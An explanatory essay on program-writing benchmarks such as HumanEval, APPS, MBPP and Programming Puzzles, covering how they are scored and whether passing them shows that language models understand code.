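# Code writing as a test of reasoning and understanding in large language models

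## How a program-writing test works

In a program-writing test, a language model receives a short description of a task and writes a program, which is then run on inputs with known answers. The program counts as correct if every output matches. These tests have been a standard way to examine language models since 2021, partly for practical reasons, but researchers have also treated the results as evidence about reasoning and comprehension. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, one of the founding sets of problems, and described its tasks as assessing "language comprehension, reasoning, algorithms, and simple mathematics".

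A language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word, part of a word or symbol. A person supplies some text, called the prompt, and the model continues it. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Because of this random drawing, called sampling, the same prompt can yield a different program each time.

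Temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, these stay the same at temperature 1 and become roughly 94% and 6% at 0.5. At 0, the software always picks the more likely token. Low temperatures suit a single attempt, but some variety helps when there are many. With one of their mid-sized models, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 worked best for one attempt and 0.8 for a hundred.

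Most of the programs in these tests are single functions, which are named pieces of code that take some input and return a result. In the programming language Python, a function usually opens with a docstring, a short description of what it should do. A unit test checks the function by running it on a chosen input and comparing the result with the expected one.

The task in a program-writing test is a form of program synthesis, which *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) defines as generating a program that satisfies given specifications. Older work stated the specification in formal logic, which is precise but rigid, or as examples of inputs and outputs, which rarely cover everything the program should do. For language models, the specification is mostly ordinary prose.

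### One problem from start to finish

HumanEval contains 164 problems, and number 121 in the set is a convenient specimen. Shortened by a few words and one example, the prompt is this:

```python
def solution(lst):
    """Given a list of integers, return the sum of the odd elements
    that are in even positions.

    solution([5, 8, 7, 1]) ==> 12
    solution([3, 3, 3, 3, 3]) ==> 9
    """
```

The prompt stops there, and the model has to supply the body of the function. Chen and colleagues gave it to Codex, a model that the AI company OpenAI had made by fine-tuning an earlier language model on public code. Left alone, Codex would have carried on past the end of the answer and written further functions, so the software cut the text off as soon as a new definition, comment or similar marker began. One of the answers, minus a redundant zero, was:

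```python
return sum(lst[i] for i in range(len(lst))
           if i % 2 == 0 and lst[i] % 2 == 1)
```

The percent sign gives the remainder after division. The code goes through the list and correctly adds up the odd values at even positions.

Here is a wrong answer that a hurried person might also write:

```python
return sum([x for idx, x in enumerate(lst) if idx%2==1 and x%2==1])
```

In everyday English, the even positions in a list are the second, fourth and sixth. Python, however, numbers positions from zero, so the first element is in position 0, which is even. The docstring omits this convention, but the examples show that it applies, since 12 is the sum of 5 and 7, the first and third elements. A model (or a person) therefore has to combine the sentence with the examples to work out the task.

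The copy of HumanEval on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets and models, has seven tests for this problem. The correct program returns the expected value on all of them. The wrong one does this:

| Input list | Expected | Wrong program returns | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 8, 7, 1 | 12 | 1 | fail |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 6 | fail |
| 30, 13, 24, 321 | 0 | 334 | fail |
| 5, 9 | 5 | 9 | fail |
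| 2, 4, 8 | 0 | 0 | pass |
| 30, 13, 23, 32 | 23 | 13 | fail |
| 3, 13, 2, 9 | 3 | 22 | fail |

A program fails if it gets any list wrong, so the single pass earns no credit. That pass was also accidental, because the list 2, 4, 8 has no odd numbers and almost any attempt at the task would return 0. A program that adds up all the numbers in even positions, without checking whether they are odd, correctly returns 12 and 9 on the first two lists and first fails on the third. How much a pass means depends a good deal on which inputs the test writer thought of. For instance, none of these seven lists contains a negative number.

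Chen and colleagues estimated that a single sample from Codex had a 0.17 chance of passing this problem. The chance was 0.9 for a function that adds 1 to every element of a list, and 0.005 for one that undoes a simple scrambling of letters. They also reported that Codex had trouble attaching the right operation to the right variable. The odd-elements problem seems to be a small example of this difficulty, since one check applies to the value and the other to its position. Because a single sample can pass or fail by chance, researchers usually take many samples per problem and score them together with a measure called pass@k.

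### Why the programs run in a sandbox

A program-writing test runs the model's code without anyone reading it first. The instructions for *human-eval*, OpenAI's software for running the HumanEval tests, include an example run of 32,800 programs, 200 for each problem. Most mistakes in such programs are harmless, but a faulty one could delete files or use up a machine's memory. Chen and colleagues were also concerned that GitHub, the code-sharing site that supplied Codex's training data, is known to contain malicious programs.

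They therefore ran everything in a sandbox, an isolated environment in which a program cannot reach the real machine. The sandbox imitated the host computer's resources, so a hostile program would interact only with the imitation, and a firewall blocked network connections that the experiment didn't need. In the public version, OpenAI disabled the line that executes the code, so that users have to read a warning before they enable it. EvalScope, another evaluation toolkit, instead runs the code directly on the user's machine by default, though its documentation strongly recommends a sandbox.

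A checker also needs a time limit, because a program with an endless loop never returns anything. EvalScope allows four seconds per problem. OpenAI's software records each program as "passed", "timed out" or "failed". OpenAI warns that some correct programs may fail if the computer is short of memory.

### Why researchers stopped comparing text

Running code is inconvenient, so for years many researchers instead compared the model's program with a reference solution written by a person. The strictest comparison is exact match, which requires identical text. The more popular one was BLEU, a score from 2002 designed for machine translation.

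BLEU measures how many short runs of tokens two texts share. For runs of one, two, three and four tokens, it takes the fraction of the candidate's runs that also occur in the reference, without letting the candidate claim the same match twice. Call these fractions p₁ to p₄. Then

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where BP is a penalty for short answers. It equals 1 if the candidate is at least as long as the reference, and e^(1 − r/c) if not, with c the candidate's length and r the reference's. People usually multiply the result by 100.

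For translated sentences this is a rough but serviceable guide, since a good translation tends to reuse the words of another good translation. Code is different. Here is one more solution to the odd-elements problem:

```python
total = 0
for value in lst[::2]:
    if value % 2:
        total += value
return total
```

The loop takes every second element, starting with the first, and adds up the odd ones. For any list of integers it returns the same result as the Codex answer, but the two have little text in common. HumanEval's reference solution is the wrong program from above with the first 1 changed to a 0. If each name, number, operator and bracket counts as one token, the wrong program gets a BLEU score of about 90 against that reference, and the correct Codex answer gets about 27. The loop scores 0 because it shares no run of three tokens with the reference, although some versions of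 BLEU would score it slightly higher.

*CodeBLEU* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020) gives similar examples. In one, a function that should compute an average returns the wrong variable but still scores 95.47. In another, renaming a variable lowers a correct program's score by more than 20 points. The paper proposes a better text comparison, also called CodeBLEU, which gives extra weight to the language's keywords, compares the grammatical structure of the two programs, and traces which variables get their values from which others. This method detects the wrong variable and penalizes the renaming less. But it still measures how close a program is to one particular solution, so the loop above would lose points because its structure differs from the reference.

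The alternative was to judge a program by what it does when it runs, which researchers call functional correctness. Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019), in *SPoC*, used this measure to evaluate a system that translated pseudocode, a line-by-line description in plain English, into the programming language C++. The system could try candidate programs on some of the tests, but its final program also had to pass hidden ones. Kulal and colleagues pointed out that "if (b)" and "if (b == true)" mean the same thing when b is a true-or-false value, though a test requiring an exact text match would reject one of them. In their results, 84 to 87% of individual translated lines were correct, but programs assembled from the system's first choice for each line worked only 17.8% of the time on new problems, because one wrong line can make the whole program fail.

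A year later Lachaux, Roziere and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages*, applied the idea to translation between programming languages. Of their system's translations from C++ to Java, 3.1% were identical to the reference and 60.9% returned the right outputs, so exact match missed nearly all of the working programs. They also concluded that BLEU does not correlate well with correctness, although in their results BLEU ranks the six directions of translation they tested in exactly the same order as the unit tests do. BLEU does misrepresent the size of the differences. Four of the directions have BLEU scores between 64.6 and 70.1, but their rates of working code range from 24.7% to 44.5%.

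More damaging evidence against BLEU came in 2021, when researchers could compare many programs written for the same problem. Chen and colleagues computed BLEU scores for Codex's HumanEval answers and plotted the scores of right and wrong answers separately for four randomly chosen problems. The two groups overlapped so much that no cutoff score would have separated them. This is probably the strongest evidence from 2021, because BLEU was supposed to pick out the correct answers to a given problem.

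*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) tested models on MBPP, a collection of basic Python exercises. For each problem, it compared the share of a model's samples that solved the problem with the average BLEU score of those samples. It found little correlation between the two across problems, and noted that renamed variables alone could give correct programs low BLEU scores.

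In APPS, a larger and harder collection, higher BLEU scores sometimes went with worse test results. Hendrycks and colleagues compared each generated program with every human solution to the problem and kept the highest score. GPT-Neo's average rose from 27.1 on introductory problems to 29.3 on competition problems, while the share of problems it fully solved fell from 3.9% to zero. Scores may not be comparable between levels, though, because harder problems call for different programs. On the same problems, a much smaller model, GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters, had higher BLEU scores than GPT-Neo at the two harder levels but passed fewer tests. The margins were under one point, so it is safer to conclude only that BLEU barely distinguished the two models.

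In October 2021, *Leveraging Automated Unit Tests for Unsupervised Code Translation* cited several recent papers that had switched to running tests. Chen and colleagues gave a simpler reason for the switch when they noted that human programmers also judge code this way. Teams usually accept new code only after it passes its tests.

Functional correctness measures whether a program works, but the researchers who built these tests also wanted to learn what a working program shows about the model's understanding. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that a good performance on APPS would indicate, among other things, an ability to "understand human intent". But Austin and colleagues found that their models, which could write working programs for more than half of the MBPP problems, were generally unable to predict what a given program would return. They took this to suggest "a large gap" between what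 the models were doing and understanding. Codex solved the odd-elements problem about one time in six, and it is not obvious whether those successes reflect a shaky grasp of what an even position is or no grasp at all.

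## Why writing a program was taken as evidence of understanding

The intuition behind treating working code as a sign of understanding is that understanding is harder to fake when writing a program than in conversation. In the odd-elements problem from the last section, for example, someone can nod along to the phrase "the odd elements that are in even positions" with only a vague idea of what it means, and others may not notice until that person has to write the function.

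A program determines what happens in every case, including cases its author never considered. The docstring doesn't mention negative numbers. Codex's answer treats a value as odd if dividing it by 2 leaves a remainder of 1. In Python, -3 % 2 gives 1, so the function counts -3 as odd. In Java, the same expression gives -1, so a word-for-word translation would leave -3 out. People can use the word "odd" for years without deciding whether it applies to negative numbers, but each of these functions gives a definite answer.

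The computer then runs the program exactly as written, whereas human readers often correct a slip without noticing it. The wrong program in the last section differs from a correct one by a single digit, so a busy reader might well approve it, but it returned 1 instead of 12. When Austin and colleagues asked their model for a function that finds the largest number one can form from a list of digits, it wrote a function that finds the largest digit. For the digits 1, 2 and 3, that function returns 3 instead of 321. This might pass as a loose answer in conversation, but it fails a unit test.

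The argument also depends on inputs that the program's author has not seen. A function could pass the examples in a docstring by storing the expected answers, but it would fail on other lists. Because there are infinitely many lists of integers, a short function that handles new ones correctly has to contain the rule in some form, and the obvious explanation is that the author grasped the rule.

Success on unseen inputs shows that a program contains the rule, but the program's author may not have worked that rule out. A student who copies a classmate's function also hands in a program that works on new inputs. Crediting the author with understanding therefore requires some assurance that the problem was new to the author. Researchers can easily hide a few test inputs, but finding a problem that is new to a model trained on a large share of the world's public code is much harder.

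### From Knuth's lecture to the benchmarks

The idea that programming tests understanding is much older than language models. In the Turing Award lecture *Computer Programming as an Art*, Knuth (1974) argued that science is whatever we understand well enough to teach to a computer, and that art is how we deal with the rest. A program is therefore "an extremely useful test for the depth of our knowledge" about a subject.

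In Knuth's lecture, the programmer is the teacher and the computer is the pupil. If the computer can follow the lesson, that is evidence that the programmer understands the subject. The lecture does not credit the computer with any understanding. A program is also much weaker evidence if someone else has already programmed the same method. Knuth did discuss researchers who wanted machines to write programs better than people can, given only a problem specification, but he doubted that anyone would ever fully reach that goal.

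The benchmarks of 2021 applied to language models the idea that writing a working program shows understanding. Hendrycks and colleagues made this argument fairly directly in their paper on the APPS benchmark, which opens with Steve Jobs's remark that programming teaches you how to think. They described expert programmers as people who can turn abstract specifications of many different cognitive tasks into concrete programs. They thought good results on APPS would indicate an ability to interpret varied specifications correctly, follow instructions and grasp human intent.

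Austin and colleagues, who published a similar test, MBPP, in the same year, were more cautious about what a pass showed. They liked code as a testing ground because a program's meaning, unlike that of ordinary language, is precisely defined by what happens when it runs. But that precision doesn't settle whether the program's author understood it. They pointed out that their model often solved a problem in only one or two of 80 attempts, which suggested to them that it was working quite differently from a person. They also thought a model must be able to predict a program's output before it can be said to understand the program, and their models mostly couldn't do this.

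### Learning from form alone

A year earlier, Bender and Koller (2020) had argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that language models could not learn meaning from the way they were trained. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or the bytes in a file, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. They write this relation as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, the thing a speaker wants to get across. To understand an expression is to get from e to i. A language model sees many e's in training but no i's, so they argue that it cannot learn which goes with which, however much text it is trained on.

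In Bender and Koller's best-known illustration, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, and eventually starts impersonating one of the speakers. It can manage small talk. When the other islander describes a new coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", which satisfies the islander. But when a bear attacks and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to offer. They argue that the islander supplied all of the meaning in the catapult reply, because people assume that whoever produces English sentences has something to say.

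Program-writing tests avoid this problem, since running code in Python involves no such assumption. But Bender and Koller's second thought experiment is about programming. They take the meaning of a Java program to be the function from its inputs to its outputs. Suppose someone trains a language model of any kind, for any length of time, on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub. The model is given only the code, with no compiler (software that translates code into machine instructions) and no examples of what any program returns. It is then asked what a given program does when it runs.

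Bender and Koller call this test ridiculous, and they made it so deliberately to show why it is unfair. A learner in this position could find out that the percent sign tends to stand between a name and a small number, often followed by "== 0", and could use the sign in all the right places. They argue, though, that nothing in the text indicates that the sign stands for a remainder, because that is a fact about what the machine does.

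In this experiment, the model has to run programs, whereas in HumanEval and the other benchmarks it has to write them. Writing a function from a docstring is arguably closer to translating English into Python. Bender and Koller discuss systems that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages. If such systems ever matched those that learn from human translations, they say, a surprising consequence of their argument would be that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. A sceptic could likewise say that writing working programs doesn't require understanding, however many a model writes. That would protect the argument from the benchmark results, but it would also mean that the argument couldn't be tested by having models write code.

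Real models were probably never in the position of the Java learner either. The web pages Austin and colleagues used for training included programming tutorials and question-and-answer sites, where people explain in English what a piece of code does and often paste its output underneath.

### What assertions could teach

Code can even contain information about its own results. An assertion is a line that stops the program with an error if some condition is false. A programmer might write:

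```python
x = 3
assert x == 3
```

Programmers usually expect their assertions to hold, so a learner that sees many of them could work out that the first line gives x the value 3. Unit tests consist largely of assertions. Bender and Koller partly accepted this objection, agreeing that a learner might conceivably learn the meaning of Java from unit tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognize and interpret them. In that case, they said, it would have some grounding (a link to something beyond the text) in addition to form. It isn't obvious that the learner needs special equipment, though, because picking up any regular connection between the two sides of "==" helps a system predict the text that comes next.

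Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, turned this dispute into mathematics. They wanted to know how much a learner could get out of assertions under ideal conditions, so they replaced the scattered assertions in real code with an assertion oracle, an imaginary source that correctly answers any question of the following kind:

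A(e₁, e₂ | c) = 1 if e₁ and e₂ have the same value in context c, and 0 otherwise

The context c is the text before and after the expression. The oracle returns only whether two expressions have the same value, not the value itself.

They then defined emulation, their term for learning a language's meaning from these answers. An emulator takes an expression, asks the oracle a finite number of questions, and produces a representation of the expression. The emulator and its representations loosely correspond to a language model and its internal states. A second procedure, with no access to the oracle, takes two representations and a context and decides whether the two expressions have the same value in that context. The two procedures succeed only if they are right about all valid expressions in all contexts. They must also work for a whole class of possible languages, because a learner doesn't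 know in advance which language it is learning.

Whether this is possible depends on whether the language is strongly transparent, meaning that each expression has the same value wherever it makes sense to use it. Simple arithmetic qualifies, since 2+6 is 8 in any sum. Python doesn't, because x can be 2 in one program and 50 in another. The condition is so strict that it rules out even ordinary local variables inside a function.

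Merrill and colleagues proved that emulation always succeeds for strongly transparent languages. The emulator goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and uses the oracle to check whether each has the same value as the target. It stops at the first match and uses that string's place in the order as the representation. For example, take a language with only the digits and a plus sign. For 2+6, the emulator tries the empty string, then 0, 1, 2 and so on, and stops at 8, the tenth string. For 4+4 it also stops at the tenth string, so the two representations match. The search always ends, at the latest when it reaches the target expression itself. Because values never depend on context in these languages, a match found once holds everywhere.

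The result is a little more limited than it sounds. The emulator learns that 2+6, 4+4 and 8 belong together and that 9 belongs elsewhere, but it represents the first three only as the number ten. Whether this amounts to grasping what eight is depends on whether one thinks there is more to know about eight than its relations to other numbers. Merrill and colleagues count it as emulating meaning, and they extend the proof to relations other than equality, though this requires much larger representations.

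### A language that assertions cannot pin down

Once the value of an expression can depend on its context, the guarantee disappears. Merrill and colleagues proved this with a family of tiny languages based on Python. A typical program looks like this:

```python
def leq() -> bool:
    return 7 < M
print(leq())
```

The 7 is visible and can be any whole number from zero up. M is hidden. It is fixed within each language but differs between languages, and in one language it is infinite. Other programs are identical except that they print True instead of leq(). The task is to decide whether leq() and True have the same value, which they do in the program with 7 if M is greater than 7.

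Suppose that M is infinite, so that leq() is always True. The emulator queries the oracle about programs containing 10, 1,000 and 1,000,000, and each time the oracle returns that the two expressions match. The emulator can make only a finite number of queries, so suppose it stops there. It would have received the same answers if M were 1,000,001, so it produces the same representations in both cases, and the procedure that compares them gives the same result for any given program. For a program containing 1,000,001, that result must be wrong in one of the two cases, because leq() is True if M is infinite and False if M is 1,000,001. With more queries, the same problem would arise for a larger finite M.

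Emulation is uncomputable for this family of languages, meaning no algorithm can do it, however fast the machine. The programs are trivial, and anyone who knows M can run them all. Merrill and colleagues compare M to a cryptographic key. They conclude that assertions in code don't necessarily give a model enough information to emulate understanding, and they expect natural language to be, if anything, harder.

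The proof depends heavily on requiring the emulator to be right about every program, including those with unimaginably large numbers. If the numbers stop at a million, the emulator can learn what it needs about M with about 20 questions, by halving the range each time, a shortcut that Merrill and colleagues mention. They also acknowledge that their definition allows no errors, although we normally say that people understand a language even if they make mistakes, and they leave a probabilistic version for future work. A human experimenter with the same oracle would have the same problem, because no finite number of trials can distinguish an infinite M from a very large one. The theorem therefore seems to be more about the limits of learning anything exactly from finite evidence than about language models.

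Other assumptions affect how the two theorems apply to real models. The programs take no input from a user. The learner gets only assertions, although real code also contains comments, names and explanations. The oracle answers any question truthfully, whereas real programmers write down only the assertions they find useful. This last assumption means the positive theorem overstates what can be learned from actual text, but it strengthens the negative theorem, since even a perfect supply of assertions isn't enough.

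*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) tested the theory experimentally. Language models trained on assertion-like text could emulate a strongly transparent artificial language, but they did worse when a minimal change made the language no longer strongly transparent. This is in line with the theorems, though a drop in performance is a much weaker result than impossibility.

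Merrill and colleagues did not consider a learner that also sees the results of running programs, except to note that other sources of information could be added to their framework as further oracles. Their example suggests that much would depend on what the results include. If the learner sees only that the program with 10 in it printed True, it learns only what it could have learned from the oracle, and the argument about M still holds. If it sees a full record of the run, with the value of every variable, it can read M directly instead of having to infer it.

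In ordinary Java or Python, a learner mostly needs to find out what each operation does, so even plain inputs and outputs would supply the grounding that Bender and Koller's learner lacked. Bender and Koller accepted that a system could conceivably learn meaning if its training data included this kind of grounding. Their argument therefore doesn't rule out that a model learns what programs mean if a developer trains it by running its programs and rewarding the ones that work. Austin and colleagues similarly conceded that their test of output prediction, which gave a negative result, was perhaps slightly unfair because they had not trained the model on a much larger collection of executions.

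### Three senses of understanding

Part of the disagreement is over what "understanding" means. Moore (2022), in *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly*, separates three views of language understanding. In the first, understanding is reliability, and a system understands if others can count on it to respond appropriately, whatever goes on inside. In the second, it is representation, and the system must form an internal state similar enough to the one the speaker intended. In the third, it is a mapping from words to what they are about, and people who hold this view often think that humans have special access to that connection. Some would also require a conscious grasp of the meaning. Trott, in *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?*, treats consciousness as a separate question, which seems sensible here because a correct function looks the same whether or not its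 author was conscious.

Working programs bear most directly on reliability, but a single passing program is weak evidence even of that. Codex solved the odd-elements problem about one time in six, a rate that we wouldn't call reliable in a person. A high success rate on many similar problems would be good evidence of reliability on problems of that kind, but it would leave open whether the model is equally reliable on longer programs or in rarer languages.

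Working code is only indirect evidence of what a model represents internally. A model that keeps track of which check applies to the position and which to the value will tend to write working code, but a model could also produce working code without doing so. Moore imagines a very large lookup table that holds a sensible response to every input. For HumanEval, the table would need only 164 entries, one for each docstring, to score 100%. Moore also points out that a person who blurts out a correct answer without thinking has not understood the question. To find out about representations, researchers have to look inside the model. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023) uses small classifiers to try to read a program's state from the model's internal activity.

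For some subjects, a program can show a connection between words and what they are about. Bender and Koller accept that people can talk about abstract worlds, such as a computer's file system. The odd-elements docstring is about lists and numbers, and the finished function works on actual lists and numbers, so there is little else for the words to refer to. But a function that calculates how much fence a garden needs can get the arithmetic right for every garden even though its author might not be able to tell a fence from a hedge.

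Moore holds that reliability is necessary for understanding, that representation is sufficient, and that a mapping is neither necessary nor sufficient. If this is right, doing badly on a program-writing test can be strong evidence that a model lacks understanding, but doing well does not settle the question. Even a bad result should be interpreted with some care, because people who understand a task also write programs with bugs.

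### What a pass licenses

The sceptics' best argument is that the same ten lines of code may be good evidence of understanding when a student writes them but poor evidence when a model does. A teacher can learn a lot about a student from a short exam because the teacher knows how students tend to think, and someone who can write the odd-elements function can almost certainly explain it and predict what it returns. As Moore puts it, humans assume that others represent things as they do, and this assumption isn't safe for a language model. Austin and colleagues, for example, found that their models could write many programs whose behavior the models couldn't predict.

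BERT, a language model from 2018, had done unexpectedly well on a test of understanding arguments. Bender and Koller recount that when other researchers added altered examples in which one part of the original was negated, BERT's performance fell to chance. It had apparently relied on particular words that happened to appear with the right answers. Bender and Koller therefore recommend analyzing a model's successes as carefully as its errors.

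Defenders can reply that sceptics keep changing the standard for understanding. In *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)*, Trott uses the name "duck camp" for people who think that a model probably understands if it behaves as if it does. The opposing camp holds that understanding requires certain underlying properties or mechanisms, whatever the behavior. The duck camp can draw on Bender and Koller's own argument that the octopus in their thought experiment would have to memorize infinitely many responses to keep impersonating a person forever, because people constantly come up with new things to say. If a model keeps handling problems that are really new, memorization can't be the explanation, and the most likely one is something more like a grasp of the rules. This is probably the defenders' best argument, and it depends entirely on the problems being new.

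The linguist Christopher Potts is also optimistic. In Luohan Academy's *Chris Potts*, Potts sees "a lot of evidence" that models are learning to connect words with human concepts, and describes them as "on the road to true understanding". Potts adds that understanding wouldn't make models trustworthy, just as it doesn't make people trustworthy.

Sugawara and Tsugita (2023), in *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding*, offer a way to argue about this without first agreeing on a definition. They object to the octopus story because failing its test proves little. A human might also have no good advice about the bear, and a model might have learned some from the web. They treat a test as evidence that should raise or lower an observer's confidence that a system understands language under stated conditions, not as a definition of understanding. For HumanEval,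 the conditions would be something like "short Python functions with English docstrings", and a claim about understanding in general would need other evidence.

How far a pass should raise that confidence follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability:

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass if the model grasps the concept) / P(pass if it does not)

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model understands a concept, and that a model that understands it would pass a coding test 90% of the time. If a model without that understanding would pass only 10% of the time, a pass raises the observer's confidence that the model understands to 90%. If the solution was in the training data, so that a model without understanding would pass 80% of the time, a pass raises that confidence only to about 53%. Sceptics and defenders can agree on every test result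 and still reach very different conclusions about whether a model understands, because they disagree about how often it could pass without understanding.

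## The first benchmarks: APPS, Programming Puzzles, HumanEval and MBPP

How often a model could pass a coding test without understanding depends a good deal on where the problems come from and how much of the answer the prompt contains. The four benchmarks released between May and August 2021 differ in both respects.

### APPS

In May 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues released APPS, which tests models much as employers and contests test human programmers. They took 10,000 problems from websites where people practice and compete, including Codeforces, Kattis and Codewars. Students on the team spent six months cleaning up the collection. The team split the problems evenly between training and testing.

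Each website rates difficulty on its own scale, so the team sorted the problems into three levels. Most programmers with a year or two of experience can solve the introductory problems, such as counting the vowels in a string. Interview problems resemble the technical questions in job interviews, and competition problems are as hard as those in the most advanced school and university contests. The test half has 1,000 introductory, 3,000 interview and 1,000 competition problems. The average problem is 293 words long.

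In one APPS problem, the input is a string of digits from 1 to 9, and the program has to count the unbroken stretches that form even numbers. For 1234 the answer is 6, because 2, 12, 4, 34, 234 and 1234 are all even. A version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) wrote a program that tried every possible start and end point and passed all 18 tests.

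The same model did much worse on a problem about counting pairs of lists. Each list has m whole numbers from 1 to n. The first list must never go down, the second must never go up, and no entry in the first may be larger than the entry in the same position in the second. GPT-2 wrote a neat program with factorials and the standard formula for combinations. Hendrycks and colleagues thought it looked plausible at first glance, but the formula had little to do with the question, and the program passed none of the tests. If n and m are both 2, there are five valid pairs, but the program prints 1. If n is larger than m, it always prints 0, although two lists of ones are always a valid pair.

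The tests came from the same websites as the problems. Problems in the test set have an average of 21.2 tests each, but some have only two, and a few wrong programs passed all the tests on those problems. Hendrycks and colleagues reported both the test case average, which is the share of tests a program passes, averaged over problems, and strict accuracy, which is the share of problems on which a program passes every test. A program that passes 20 of a problem's 21 tests gets about 95% on the first measure and zero on the second. Strict accuracy is the better measure of whether a model has solved a problem, because some problems have only "YES" and "NO" as possible answers, and a program that always prints "NO" could get a lot of partial credit.

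The best model was GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter model from the research group EleutherAI. Hendrycks and colleagues had fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the training half of APPS. It fully solved 3.9% of the introductory problems, 0.57% of the interview problems and none of the competition problems, or about 56 of 5,000 in all. On the introductory problems, its programs passed an average of 14.7% of the test cases.

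OpenAI's GPT-3 was about 65 times larger than GPT-Neo but solved only three problems. It was not fine-tuned on APPS and was given only two solved examples in its prompt, a method known as few-shot prompting. About 59% of its programs for introductory problems contained syntax errors, which stop Python from running the code, compared with about 3% for GPT-Neo. Some of GPT-3's programs would have worked with correct formatting, so its score probably understates how many problems it had roughly the right approach to, though it's hard to say by how much.

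### Programming Puzzles

The second benchmark does without English descriptions, at least in principle. Schuster, Kalyan and colleagues (2021), in *Programming Puzzles*, presented a collection called P3, in which each problem is itself a short Python function. The solver has to find an input that makes the function return True. Here is an easy one:

```python
def f(y: str):
    return y[::-1] + "world" == "Hello world"
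```

The expression `y[::-1]` reverses y, so the answer is "Hello " written backwards, with the space at the front. Solvers usually submit a short program that produces the answer, because some answers are very long.

P3 needs no answer key, since anyone can check an answer by running the puzzle's function on it. If a puzzle has several answers, they all count. The odd-elements problem in HumanEval depends on what "even positions" means, but a puzzle has no such ambiguity because its code determines whether an answer is correct. A badly designed puzzle either has no solution or has one its designer didn't expect, but the marking is still fair because this is the same for every solver.

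One puzzle requires a string of Python code that evaluates to itself. The researchers' own solution was 88 characters long, and GPT-3 found a five-character one. This was presumably "quine", the name of the variable that holds the answer, so Python looks up the variable and gets the same word back. The solution is valid but probably doesn't show much skill at writing programs that reproduce themselves.

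The format corresponds to NP, a central idea in computer science. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes, even if finding that proof might take a very long time. "Quickly" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. For example, checking that one number divides another takes a single division, but finding a divisor of a very large number can be extremely hard.

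To connect P3 with NP, Schuster and colleagues restated the puzzles as a yes-or-no problem: given a function f, some fixed data x and a time limit of t steps, is there a y for which f(y, x) returns True in time? This problem is in NP because a computer can check any proposed y by running f for t steps. It is also NP-complete, which means that every problem in NP can be translated into it. This works because every problem in NP has, by definition, a fast checking program, which can serve as f.

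However, NP-completeness concerns the worst case and is a poor guide to how hard any particular puzzle is. Schuster and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle that asks for a divisor of a 60-digit number but states one in a comment, so a solver only has to read the comment. They then used a converter to turn the same factoring problem into a logical formula, another standard form for NP problems. The puzzle became hard because the formula had 113,878 variables and no comment.

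### The Tower of Hanoi

P3 also includes some famous puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks stands on the first of three towers, with the largest disk at the bottom. The player moves one disk at a time, never onto a smaller one, until the whole stack is on the third tower. Slightly rearranged, the P3 version is:

```python
def f(moves, num_disks=8):
    state = [1] * num_disks
    for i, j in moves:
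        disk = state.index(i)
        assert disk <= (state + [1, 2, 3]).index(j), "bigger disk on top"
        state[disk] = j
    return state == [3] * num_disks
```

The list `state` records which tower each disk is on, from the smallest disk to the largest. It starts as eight 1s and must end as eight 3s. For each move from tower i to tower j, the function finds the top disk on tower i and stops with an error if tower j holds a smaller one.

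The function checks the rules but contains no strategy. The usual strategy is recursive, meaning it solves a problem by first solving smaller versions of it. It moves eight disks by moving the top seven to the middle tower, moving the largest disk across, and then moving the seven on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves for n disks, then M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1. With M(1) = 1, this gives 2ⁿ − 1, or 255 moves for eight disks. A program could also find the answer by searching the 6,561 possible arrangements of the disks, so solving the puzzle doesn't prove that the solver thought of recursion.

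Codex solved this puzzle in about 0.03% of its attempts. The function never mentions Hanoi, but Codex's solution included a link to the Wikipedia article on the Tower of Hanoi. When Schuster and colleagues renamed `num_disks` to `n` and removed the words "bigger disk on top", Codex no longer solved it. They suggested the changes may have weakened the association with the Tower of Hanoi.

This is a reasonable guess, and the link makes it more plausible. But because the success rate is so low, failure on the altered version is weak evidence unless there were very many attempts. Even on the original puzzle, 1,000 attempts would all fail about 74% of the time, and 10,000 would all fail about 5% of the time.

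### How Codex and people did on the puzzles

Codex solved 18% of all 397 puzzles with one try each and 80% with up to 1,000 tries, when the prompt contained five solved examples and an English description of each puzzle. Without the descriptions, the scores fell to 11% and 75%. The descriptions evidently helped Codex, even though each puzzle is complete without them.

The overall score also depends on the mix of puzzles. Schuster and colleagues added 164 puzzles based on HumanEval, which came out before the final version of their paper. Within 1,000 tries, Codex solved 155 of these (95%) but only 162 of the other 233 (70%). It solved four of the 23 classic puzzles, the group that includes the Tower of Hanoi.

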